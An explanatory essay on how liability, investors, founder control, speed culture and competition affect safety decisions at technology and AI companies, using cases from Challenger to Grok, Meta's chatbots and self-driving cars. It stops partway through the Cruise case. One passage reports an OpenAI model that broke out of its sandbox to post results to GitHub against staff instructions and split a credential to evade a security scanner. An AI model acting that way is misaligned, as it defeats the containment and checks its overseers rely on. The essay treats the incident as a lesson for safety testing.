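# How founder and firm incentives shape attention to safety in fast-moving technology companies

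## How a company's incentives reach its safety decisions

Companies that develop new technology make most of the decisions about its safety before any regulator or court becomes involved. They make these decisions while investors wait for growth and rivals work on similar products. Critics argue that such companies give too little attention to harm, but disagree about whether to blame a culture that prizes speed, founders with too much power, or competition. Defenders answer that fast companies find and fix faults sooner, and that a bad safety record drives customers away. Much of the argument now concerns frontier AI companies, the few firms (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable general AI models.

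Most of the risk comes from a few decisions. A company must decide how long to test a product before release and who can stop a launch. It matters whether that person is also responsible for sales. The company must also decide what to tell customers and regulators about known faults and, once the product is in use, when a fault is serious enough for a recall.

In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), compares several of these. Meta's framework ruled out releasing any model the company rated high risk, and called for stopping development at the level above. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, the head of a business unit could approve a model in the second-highest risk class, while a model in the highest class needed approval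 from an independent committee. Most such commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have so far had little chance to check whether companies keep them.

### Harm that falls on other people

An external harm, or externality, is harm that a company's product does to people outside the company and that does not appear in its accounts. Pollution is the textbook example. A leaking waste dump makes its neighbours ill and lowers the value of their houses, but the owner's accounts include neither harm.

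Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. (Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, which is relevant to the paper's arguments about insurance.) Customers who expect a product to hurt them pay less for it or go elsewhere, so a company has a commercial reason to prevent such accidents even where the law is weak. For example, a chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and a company that fixed this would win business. The incentive is weaker when customers cannot see how safe the product is. It gives almost no protection to the victim of a cyberattack by somebody else's AI model, because the victim is not a customer and cannot take their business elsewhere.

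The nearest thing to an official statement of the problem for AI is the report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes the problem as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images, and a company has less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful one. It is unclear whether existing liability law fits, because responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model and the user, and because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. The report is cautious throughout, saying that companies "may" face such trade-offs, and it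 leaves open how far any particular company has given in to these incentives.

### Limited liability and the $100 million company

Limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they put into a company, however much damage it does. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists several benefits from earlier research, including that shareholders need not watch managers so closely and can safely spread their savings over many firms. But victims are left with any damage that exceeds the company's own assets.

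An invented example shows how this changes a release decision. A company worth $100m has a product almost ready. If it releases now, it beats a rival to market and gains $30m, but there is a 5% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $2bn. If it waits, it finds and repairs the fault but gives up the $30m.

If the accident happens, the company can lose at most $130m. At a five per cent chance, its expected loss is $6.5m, so the $30m gain from the release leaves it $23.5m better off on average. The accident would do $2bn of damage, so the expected harm to society is $100m. Subtracting the same $30m gain leaves society with an expected loss of $70m, or more if part of the $30m is money the rival would otherwise have earned. If the company had to pay for all the damage and could afford to, it would face the same expected loss of $70m and would wait.

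With its losses capped, the company gains from release at any accident risk below about 23% (30 divided by 130). Society gains only if the risk is below 1.5% (30 divided by 2,000).

Economists call a company "judgment proof" when it cannot pay what a court would order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either takes everything. Shavell derived two errors from this. Such a company takes on activities it should avoid; his example is an electric utility with $100m of assets building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It then spends too little on running the plant safely.

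The invented company would make the second error too. Say a test costs $6m, causes no delay and cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. The test spares outsiders $80m of expected harm but saves the company only about $5m, so the company would skip it. A fully liable company would run the test and then release the product, because the $30m gain covers the $6m test and the remaining $20m of expected damage.

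How much care a judgment-proof company takes also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability it pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell showed that negligence gives such a company a stronger incentive to take care. If proper care means running the $6m test, running it frees the company from the whole $6.5m expected loss, so the test is worth buying. A company with less than $120m to lose would still skip it. The rule also works only if a court can tell what proper care would have been. That may be hard with AI systems, because Bengio and colleagues report that people often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice.

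Field evidence supports both parts of Shavell's argument, though it comes from older industries. In 2001 Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then did much less environmental damage and produced less, while most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The large drillers' rate of water-protection violations barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019). One would expect this if the large firms already had enough at stake to be careful.

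Akey and Appel studied a change in the other direction, the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional courts already applied a narrow rule, so plants in those regions served as a comparison group. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection raised their toxic ground emissions by 5–9% relative to the others. Their output did not detectably change, but their work on cleaner production processes fell by 15–17%. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. The rise in emissions was moderate and concerned routine pollution. It is harder to measure how far limited liability loosens precautions against a rare catastrophe.

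Companies can also move a liability to somebody who will never pay it. US law requires owners to seal old oil and gas wells, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells tend to pass to lower-revenue firms, and that wells that change hands keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be sealed.

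A judgment-proof firm will seldom fix the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. For Shavell's person with $30,000, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses he would never have paid himself. Governments can instead require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) discussed the drawbacks in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. Either requirement may exclude poorer firms whose work is worthwhile, and insurance makes a firm less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions.

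Trout examined whether AI companies are judgment proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, by asking whether they could survive a bill of $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but many startups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These findings rest on 2025 accounts and will have dated quickly because the companies are growing so fast. The damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed the assets of any of these companies.

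Trout had expected the main problem to be judgment-proofness, meaning that a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, but came to think that other pressures mattered more. One reason was Trout's gut feeling that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't run OpenAI and xAI very differently if the companies had to keep $20bn in cash against accidents. This proves little, but it is a reason to look at the people who provide the money and the people who hold the votes.

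### Investors, shares and votes

Many technology companies begin with venture capital. A venture fund collects money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy individuals and buys stakes in young companies, most of which will disappoint. *Adventure Capital*, Pollman's history of the industry and its law, describes power-law returns as central to the business, meaning that one or two investments earn most of a fund's profit. ARD, an early American fund, made most of its gains over 25 years from a single company, Digital Equipment Corporation.

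A fund that puts $5m into each of 20 companies can lose its whole investment in 19 of them and still turn $100m into $500m, provided the last one grows a hundredfold. The most it can lose on any company is $5m, whether the company closes quietly or fails after a disaster that ruins thousands of strangers. So the fund looks for risky companies that might become enormous, and has little interest in those that will only do well.

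Investors also face a deadline, because funds usually run for 10 to 12 years and each successful company has to be sold or listed on a stock exchange within roughly that time. They provide money in stages, often tied to milestones, and can stop funding a company between stages. A safety delay that makes a startup miss a milestone may therefore cost it much more than a few months' revenue. Investors also commonly sit on the board and can veto certain major decisions.

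Founders and employees usually take part of their pay in shares or options that they earn over several years. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. It gains value when the share price climbs, and its holder can let it lapse if the price collapses. Options therefore limit the holder's losses without capping the gains, as limited liability does for shareholders. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution after the Supreme Court's decision came from firms whose executives' pay rewarded volatility in this way. In a startup, the engineer who might ask for another month of testing often holds options too.

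Founder control is a founder's power to overrule the board or the other owners. It usually comes from dual-class shares, where one class carries many more votes per share than the other. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a tenth of the company casts about 53% of the votes. Staying private gives further freedom, because private companies face far lighter disclosure rules. Pollman reports that Altman wanted to keep OpenAI private because, in developing superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that public investors "would view very strangely". This freedom would let a company give up profit for safety, but also take risks that outside shareholders would have questioned.

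### Culture, founders and competition

The three explanations for neglected safety concern different things, though people often treat them as one, and all three may fit a given scandal. The case of the $100m company helps to separate them.

Culture affects what people notice. Suppose the engineers have grown used to a fault and tell the board that the chance of an accident is 0.5%, when it is 5%. Even a fully liable company would then expect only $10m of damage and would release the product in good conscience. The founder explanation concerns the person who decides. In this case the board hears the correct figure of 5%, but the founder does not believe it, or wants to be first for reasons beyond the $30m. Competition affects how much waiting would cost the company, whoever decides. Waiting costs $30m because a rival might release first. If it cost only $5m, the company would wait even with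 its losses capped, since it expects to lose $6.5m from an accident if it releases now.

These accounts make different predictions about what happens when one part of the situation changes.

| Explanation | A new leader replaces the founder | The rival disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Little changes at first, because the same staff pass on the same reports | There is more time to test, but people go on overlooking the same faults |
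| Founders | Decisions change on the same information, for better or worse depending on the successor | Little changes, because the founder still wants to launch |
| Competition | Little changes, because the successor loses just as much by waiting | Testing takes longer, because delay has become cheap |

Real companies rarely provide such a clean test. Founders hire the first employees and set their habits, so a founder's influence can continue after the founder leaves. Boards tend to remove founders after something has gone wrong, so a company that then becomes more careful may be reacting to the scandal rather than to the founder's departure. A startup that loses a rival may still hurry because it is running out of its investors' money, and Trout suspects that for many AI startups the fear of going out of business adds to the pressure of the race. Limited liability is the same in every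 cell of the table.

A remedy for one of these causes can leave the others untouched. A stronger board can overrule a reckless founder, but it cannot act on a warning it never receives. A testing rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release, but it does not help engineers who no longer recognize the fault they are supposed to test for.

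## The case that a culture of speed hides harm

Critics who blame culture argue that, even if no one at a company is callous, people under constant pressure to release the next version stop noticing some harms, and those who do notice cannot get decision-makers to take the harm into account.

### From a programmers' motto to a business method

The phrase "move fast and break things" comes from Facebook. By 2012 posters all over the company's campus carried a version of it, next to "done is better than perfect", according to Fortune (2012). In *Facebook IPO*, the letter to investors that accompanied the company's stock market filing, Zuckerberg (2012) argued that growing companies slow down too much because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that a company that never breaks anything is probably too slow. In a more casual remark that appears in Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg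 Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?*, he said it was more useful to make things happen and apologise later than to perfect every detail and get nothing done.

This is sensible advice for programmers. Facebook could test thousands of versions of the site at once and drop the failures, and engineers could repair a broken page. Zuckerberg noted that his examples all came from engineering, but he then turned the same principles into values for running the whole company, even though a leaked photograph can't be undone the way a broken page can be fixed. When he weighed mistakes against missed opportunities, he also considered only Facebook's own. He wrote at length about society, but almost entirely about what it would gain as Facebook grew. Critics see a danger in his sincerity, because someone who believes that growth does good has little reason to look for the harm.

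In 2014 Zuckerberg replaced Facebook's motto, "move fast and break things", with "move fast with stable infrastructure", because fixing bugs had begun to slow the company's own engineers down.

In their book *Blitzscaling* (2018), Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Chris Yeh made speed into a general strategy, in which a company grows as fast as possible under uncertainty and accepts waste and errors in order to take a market first. The strategy is meant for markets where each new user makes a service more useful to the others, so the first company to get big tends to stay on top. In such markets, coming second does a company more harm than wasting money. A company growing that fast has more problems than people to solve them, so the book advises it to let some fires burn while fighting the ones that could kill the company. Hoffman and Yeh also discussed responsibility, and wanted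 companies to act early on risks that could damage a whole system. But harm to people outside the company can go on for years without threatening the company itself, so a company following this advice is likely to deal with that harm last.

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title term for a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If regulators do respond, the company mobilises its users. When New York's mayor proposed a cap on Uber in 2015, the company added a button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait under his policy and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

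Laws that limit the number of taxis, or force carmakers to sell through dealers, protect established firms at least as much as the public. Defying them doesn't necessarily endanger anyone, and *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) presents such defiance as an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. Critics worry that defiance will become a habit, because the same tactics also work against rules that do protect people. By the time a regulator has evidence of harm, millions of voters may depend on the service.

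### How harm drops out of a decision

A company sees its growth figures every day, but evidence of harm tends to appear later and in other organisations' records. Suppose a video app tests an autoplay setting on 1% of its users for two weeks and finds that viewing time rises by 3%. If the setting also keeps some teenagers awake at night, the evidence will appear over the following year in school reports and doctors' notes, where it will be hard to separate from the effects of everything else in their lives. Nobody has suppressed evidence of harm, but when the team meets to decide, its only figure supports releasing the setting.

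De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, writing a year after ChatGPT's release, described two cases in which a problem took a long time to find. Dutch authorities used algorithms to detect welfare fraud, and it took years for the full problem to emerge, including the use of ethnic origin as a risk factor. By then the authorities had demanded huge repayments from people who had made a simple mistake on a form, and some of those people had taken their own lives. In American bail hearings, engineers kept revising an algorithm to reduce racial bias until a researcher found that the problem was how judges overruled it. Both cases involve public authorities, which are not known for moving fast, so they show that harm from a complicated system can take years to trace whatever the culture of the people who built it. A company that reaches 100 million users in that time will have harmed more people before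 it finds the problem.

A culture of speed also puts the burden of proof on people who want to delay a launch. Zuckerberg's letter praised a saying among Facebook's engineers, "Code wins arguments", meaning that people should build a prototype and see what works instead of debating for days. Someone who wants to delay a launch has no prototype to show. Suppose an engineer fears that a new messaging feature will help strangers reach children, and that it will in fact seriously harm one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of showing no cases. If the engineer has to prove the danger, the feature is launched, and among 100 million users it harms about 1,000.

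If the launch team had to prove safety instead, it would need a trial of about 300,000 users with no cases to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 users is too small to prove either harm or safety at that rate, so the outcome depends on which side the company requires to prove its claim.

Even a well-founded warning may have no effect if safety staff can only advise. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against Meta. In early 2024 Meta was working on companion chatbots that could engage in romantic talk. Ravi Sinha, its head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, and the global head of safety agreed. Staff also pushed for a control that would let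 parents switch the chatbots off. In March an employee wrote that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The staff could do no more than raise the matter with the people in charge.

The filing includes no messages by Zuckerberg, and Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. Meta's spokesman pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults creating under-age romantic partners. The safety staff seem to have won the argument on Sinha's point, although the Wall Street Journal found sexualised under-age characters among Meta's chatbots in April 2025. They lost the argument over parental controls. In January 2026 Meta withdrew the companions from teenagers while it prepared a new version.

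### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

When repeated small breaches of its own safety standards end well, a group can come to treat them as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

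The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They worked out that the ring would have held even with much more erosion, and judged the risk acceptable. They found more erosion after later flights, and after a cold launch in January 1985 they found that gas had got past the first ring. Each time they analyzed the damage, took their analysis through the formal reviews and accepted a little more damage as normal.

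The 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight all returned safely, and that reassured people more than it should have. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 29% of the time.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, with unusual cold forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers said their data were inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had to prove the launch was unsafe, when in earlier reviews he had always had to prove that a launch was safe.

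Vaughan found that people had followed the rules, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. An inspector looking for violations would therefore have found the paperwork in order. Years of pressure over schedules and budgets had shaped what people saw as normal, and the signs of danger were spread across so many offices and reports that few people saw the pattern.

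Challenger is good evidence that an organisation can lose sight of a danger it has documented, but weak evidence that Silicon Valley's culture is to blame. NASA was a government agency with no founder in charge, no shareholders and far more procedure than any start-up. A company that releases a new version every week may still lose sight of a danger sooner, because it has about fifty chances a year to get used to a fault.

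### Grok's safeguards and Meta's chatbot rules

Two cases from consumer AI have given critics reason to say that the old culture is back. One concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built into the social network X. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on sources including more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Several described a change after Musk returned to the office in spring 2025. He championed a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. The company had once advised staff to skip sexual material when reviewing data so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by summer it had dropped that rule.

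X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but they struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had two or three people, while some rivals had dozens. A worker on the image generator estimated that, from spring 2025, Grok fulfilled about 90% of the requests they saw to "undress" someone. In December, xAI added the image-editing tools to X for anyone with an account.

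The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. Much of the account of what happened inside xAI comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, who may have reasons to think badly of the company. But the Post also obtained a waiver asking staff to accept work with sexual content, and it verified instructions for one of Grok's companion characters to be possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS".

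Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's questions. Musk said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors from Grok, that it refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if a hostile prompt gets around this, "we fix the bug immediately". Fixing the problem after it appears was the 2012 approach to a broken web page, but it does little for a woman whose altered photograph has already spread across X.

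Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation from August 2025, describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. A chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted that it had enforced those policies inconsistently.

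Someone had evidently thought about where to set the limit, and several departments had accepted one that Meta would not defend in public. In this they resemble Vaughan's engineers, though without earlier drafts it is impossible to tell whether the standard slipped gradually or was the same from the start.

*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises another story about Meta's chatbots that Reuters published the same day. Thongbue Wongbandue, a man with a cognitive impairment, was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot that he believed was a real person. His conversations with it would have counted as a success if measured by time spent chatting.

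### Culture or plain profit-seeking

Both cases also fit a simpler explanation, that the companies understood the harm and expected to gain anyway. The two explanations differ in what the people in charge believed. In a cultural failure, they think the risk is small or never hear of it, whereas leaders seeking profit know the risk and accept it because most of the damage will fall on others.

Internal documents sometimes show whether a company knew about a harm or missed it. Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10% of its 2024 revenue, and estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day, according to the reporting honoured in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta called the revenue estimate rough and too broad, but the estimates show that it knew about the scam ads. X could hardly claim ignorance either, because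 it had been warned repeatedly, though confusion over whom to contact may explain some of the delay. The chatbot rules look more like a cultural failure, because the people whose job was to object had approved them.

A failure that hurts the company itself suggests carelessness, because a company that only wants profit will still guard against faults that cost it money. NASA lost a crew and a shuttle and did not fly another for 32 months, so its managers had a self-interested reason to wait for warmer weather. The Grok scandal was less clearly bad for business. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. A news report quoted by Gruber (2026) cites two recent xAI employees who estimated that pornographic images, adult role-play and similar uses drove well over half of Grok's traffic.

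The biggest AI companies also want users, yet they typically kept strict limits on images of real people, which is hard to explain by profit alone. But xAI had more to gain from taking a risk, because Grok had long ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings.

Habits usually change slowly, whereas a company that is weighing costs can change course as soon as they rise. In a statement quoted by PBS, X's safety team announced a worldwide block on using the Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But X promised to block the creation of such images only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", which suggests that X was considering penalties.

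Another possibility is that the person in charge understood the warning and rejected it on principle. A former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The New Mexico filing contains a summary of a February 2024 meeting at which Zuckerberg reportedly wanted Meta to stress "choice and non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than his staff had proposed. If these accounts are accurate, more attentive engineers would have changed little, because the founder had already heard the objection and disagreed.

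## The case that moving fast makes products safer

Defenders of speed agree with critics that a company cannot foresee every harm before a launch. They conclude that the company should launch sooner and in small steps, because much of the evidence about harm does not exist until people use the product. They add that small changes are easy to undo, and that people may die while a company delays a useful product.

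### Faults that only use reveals

Iterative deployment means releasing a product in steps and fixing the problems that appear in use. Suppose an AI coding assistant deletes a user's files once in every 50,000 sessions. Testers who run 5,000 sessions have about a 90% chance of seeing no deletions. If the company then gives the assistant to 20,000 volunteers, who run 200,000 sessions in the first week, it should expect about four deletions and has a 98% chance of at least one. Launching to five million equally active users instead would cause about 1,000 deletions in the first week. More testing might also find the fault, but only if the testers used the assistant as customers do.

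OpenAI has made this argument more explicitly than any other AI company, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, which would have left little to learn from releasing weaker systems. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Releasing them in turn also gives society time to adapt.

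OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it first withheld for fear of misuse, as an example of its old thinking. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, accused it of rewriting history, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. OpenAI had in fact released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, which looks much like a slower form of iterative deployment.

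There is decent evidence that companies learn things from the use of their products that they would not have guessed. After two years of selling access to its early language models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more detailed example. The company had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of one experiment only to an internal chat channel, but the public project it was working on called for results to be posted on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it split an access credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise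 it.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this, because earlier models stopped when they met an obstacle. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the behaviour they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

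OpenAI was describing its own success and did not publish what share of faults it caught, but the example still supports the claim that tests miss things. It gives less support to moving fast, because the company found the faults by limiting the model to a small group of staff whom it monitored.

### Small changes and the DORA surveys

Programmers have a second reason to release often. If each change to a program has a 1% chance of breaking something, a team that releases 100 changes together has a 63% chance of at least one fault, and any of the 100 changes could be the cause. A team that releases the same changes one at a time will cause as many faults on average, but each time it will know which change to undo. It can also try each change on 1% of users first, so that few people encounter a fault.

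The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud whose surveys underlie *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA asks people who build software how often their teams release and how often a release fails. Over the years, it has found that teams that release often also tend to report fewer failures, so speed and stability need not conflict.

The latest results complicate this. The 2025 edition focused on AI tools that help people write code, and drew on about 5,000 respondents and more than 100 hours of interviews, according to TechTarget. Encore, a software vendor, compared the results with the previous year's. In 2024, a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the amount of work it delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. In 2025, teams that used more AI delivered more work, but their releases were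 still less stable. One possible reason is that AI makes it easy to write large changes, so teams would lose the advantage of small ones.

A survey like this cannot show that releasing more often makes software safer. A team with good automatic tests can release every day and rarely fail, but a team without them might only break things more often if it copied that schedule. Respondents are also reporting on their own teams. In 2026 data from DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work, however, the industries that delivered most slowly, including finance, reported the highest quality. Those ratings are also opinions, and banks may take more care over everything.

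The definition of failure is also a difficulty. Teams count a release as failed when they notice a problem and have to repair it. In such a survey, they would report a video app's autoplay setting that keeps teenagers awake as a successful release.

### The price of waiting

The third argument is about the people whom a delayed product would have saved. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation. It compares allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

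*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of RAND's scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save about 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach the same share of driving in only 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

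Early self-driving cars would prevent few deaths directly. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer than human drivers did a tenth of the driving, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would prevent more than 26,000. Nearly all the benefit of starting early therefore comes from getting much safer cars into wide use sooner. This assumes that cars improve faster once many of them are on the road.

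Kalra and Groves ran about 500 scenarios, and in the long run early release saved more lives in all of them. That sounds stronger than it is, because the model does not predict how quickly the cars will improve or how quickly people will buy them. As RAND explains, users supply those figures and the model works out the deaths. Waiting did about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. (Kalra's husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

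The two researchers were also more cautious than their headline number suggests. Kalra warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cause the most deaths of all. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes their conclusion that a "middle ground" between barely better than human drivers and nearly perfect might be best. There was also no agreed way to tell when a car was 10% safer than a human driver. Earlier research had found that proving it by test driving alone would take decades or longer. That supports the case for release, but it also means that a company could sell a car that it sincerely but wrongly believed was safer than a human driver.

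Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, extended the argument to all of AI in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his view that free markets are the best way to support technology and that markets and innovation drive an endless upward spiral. He argued that AI could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that an AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

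If a delay keeps a working treatment from patients, some of them will die, and those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the victims. Andreessen is right to count them, but he leaves out the people a release can kill. Much of what AI companies release also doesn't save lives. If Meta had spent another year on its companion chatbots, for example, no patient would have gone without treatment. His claim about "any" deceleration would hold only if every delay prevented more good than harm, and that has to be worked out product by product, as Kalra and Groves tried to do for cars.

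### Waymo and Cruise

Self-driving cars are a good test of this argument because crashes are fairly easy to count and human drivers provide a comparison. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024 (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). By September 2026 it was in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

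By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, by the same comparison, or about three instead of about 58.

These are the company's own figures, but IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, found a similar result for injuries. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million driverless miles, and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They had 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco but 4% more in Austin, where they had driven little.

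The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of the study. Waymo did not use freeways in those years, and its cars often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in them. The second limit probably matters less than it seems, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. Deaths are too rare to compare, since human drivers would have caused only about three over 271 million miles at the national average rate.

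Waymo's data also suggest that its crash rate fell as its cars drove more. The company reports 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed during its first 71.1 million driverless miles. Its later totals imply about 45 in the next 200 million miles, roughly half the rate. New routes or new hardware may explain some of the drop, but its direction matches Kalra and Groves's assumption that the cars improve with use. The cars were already much safer than human drivers before most of that driving took place.

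The repairs have been less consistent. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, all 3,791 affected cars had an interim fix by the end of that day, faster than any maker of ordinary cars could manage. Waymo has had more difficulty with stopped school buses. It had finished updating its cars by November 2025 so that they would no longer pass buses with flashing red lights, but most of the recorded violations came afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. That November, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country while it worked on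 a repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, moved faster. Founded in 2013, it began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, before Waymo opened there. By June 2022 it was charging for them. It soon had permits for Phoenix, was working on expanding to Austin, and looked into Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM told investors that the goal was to deliver the service "as soon as possible", and that safety would limit how fast it grew.

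On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

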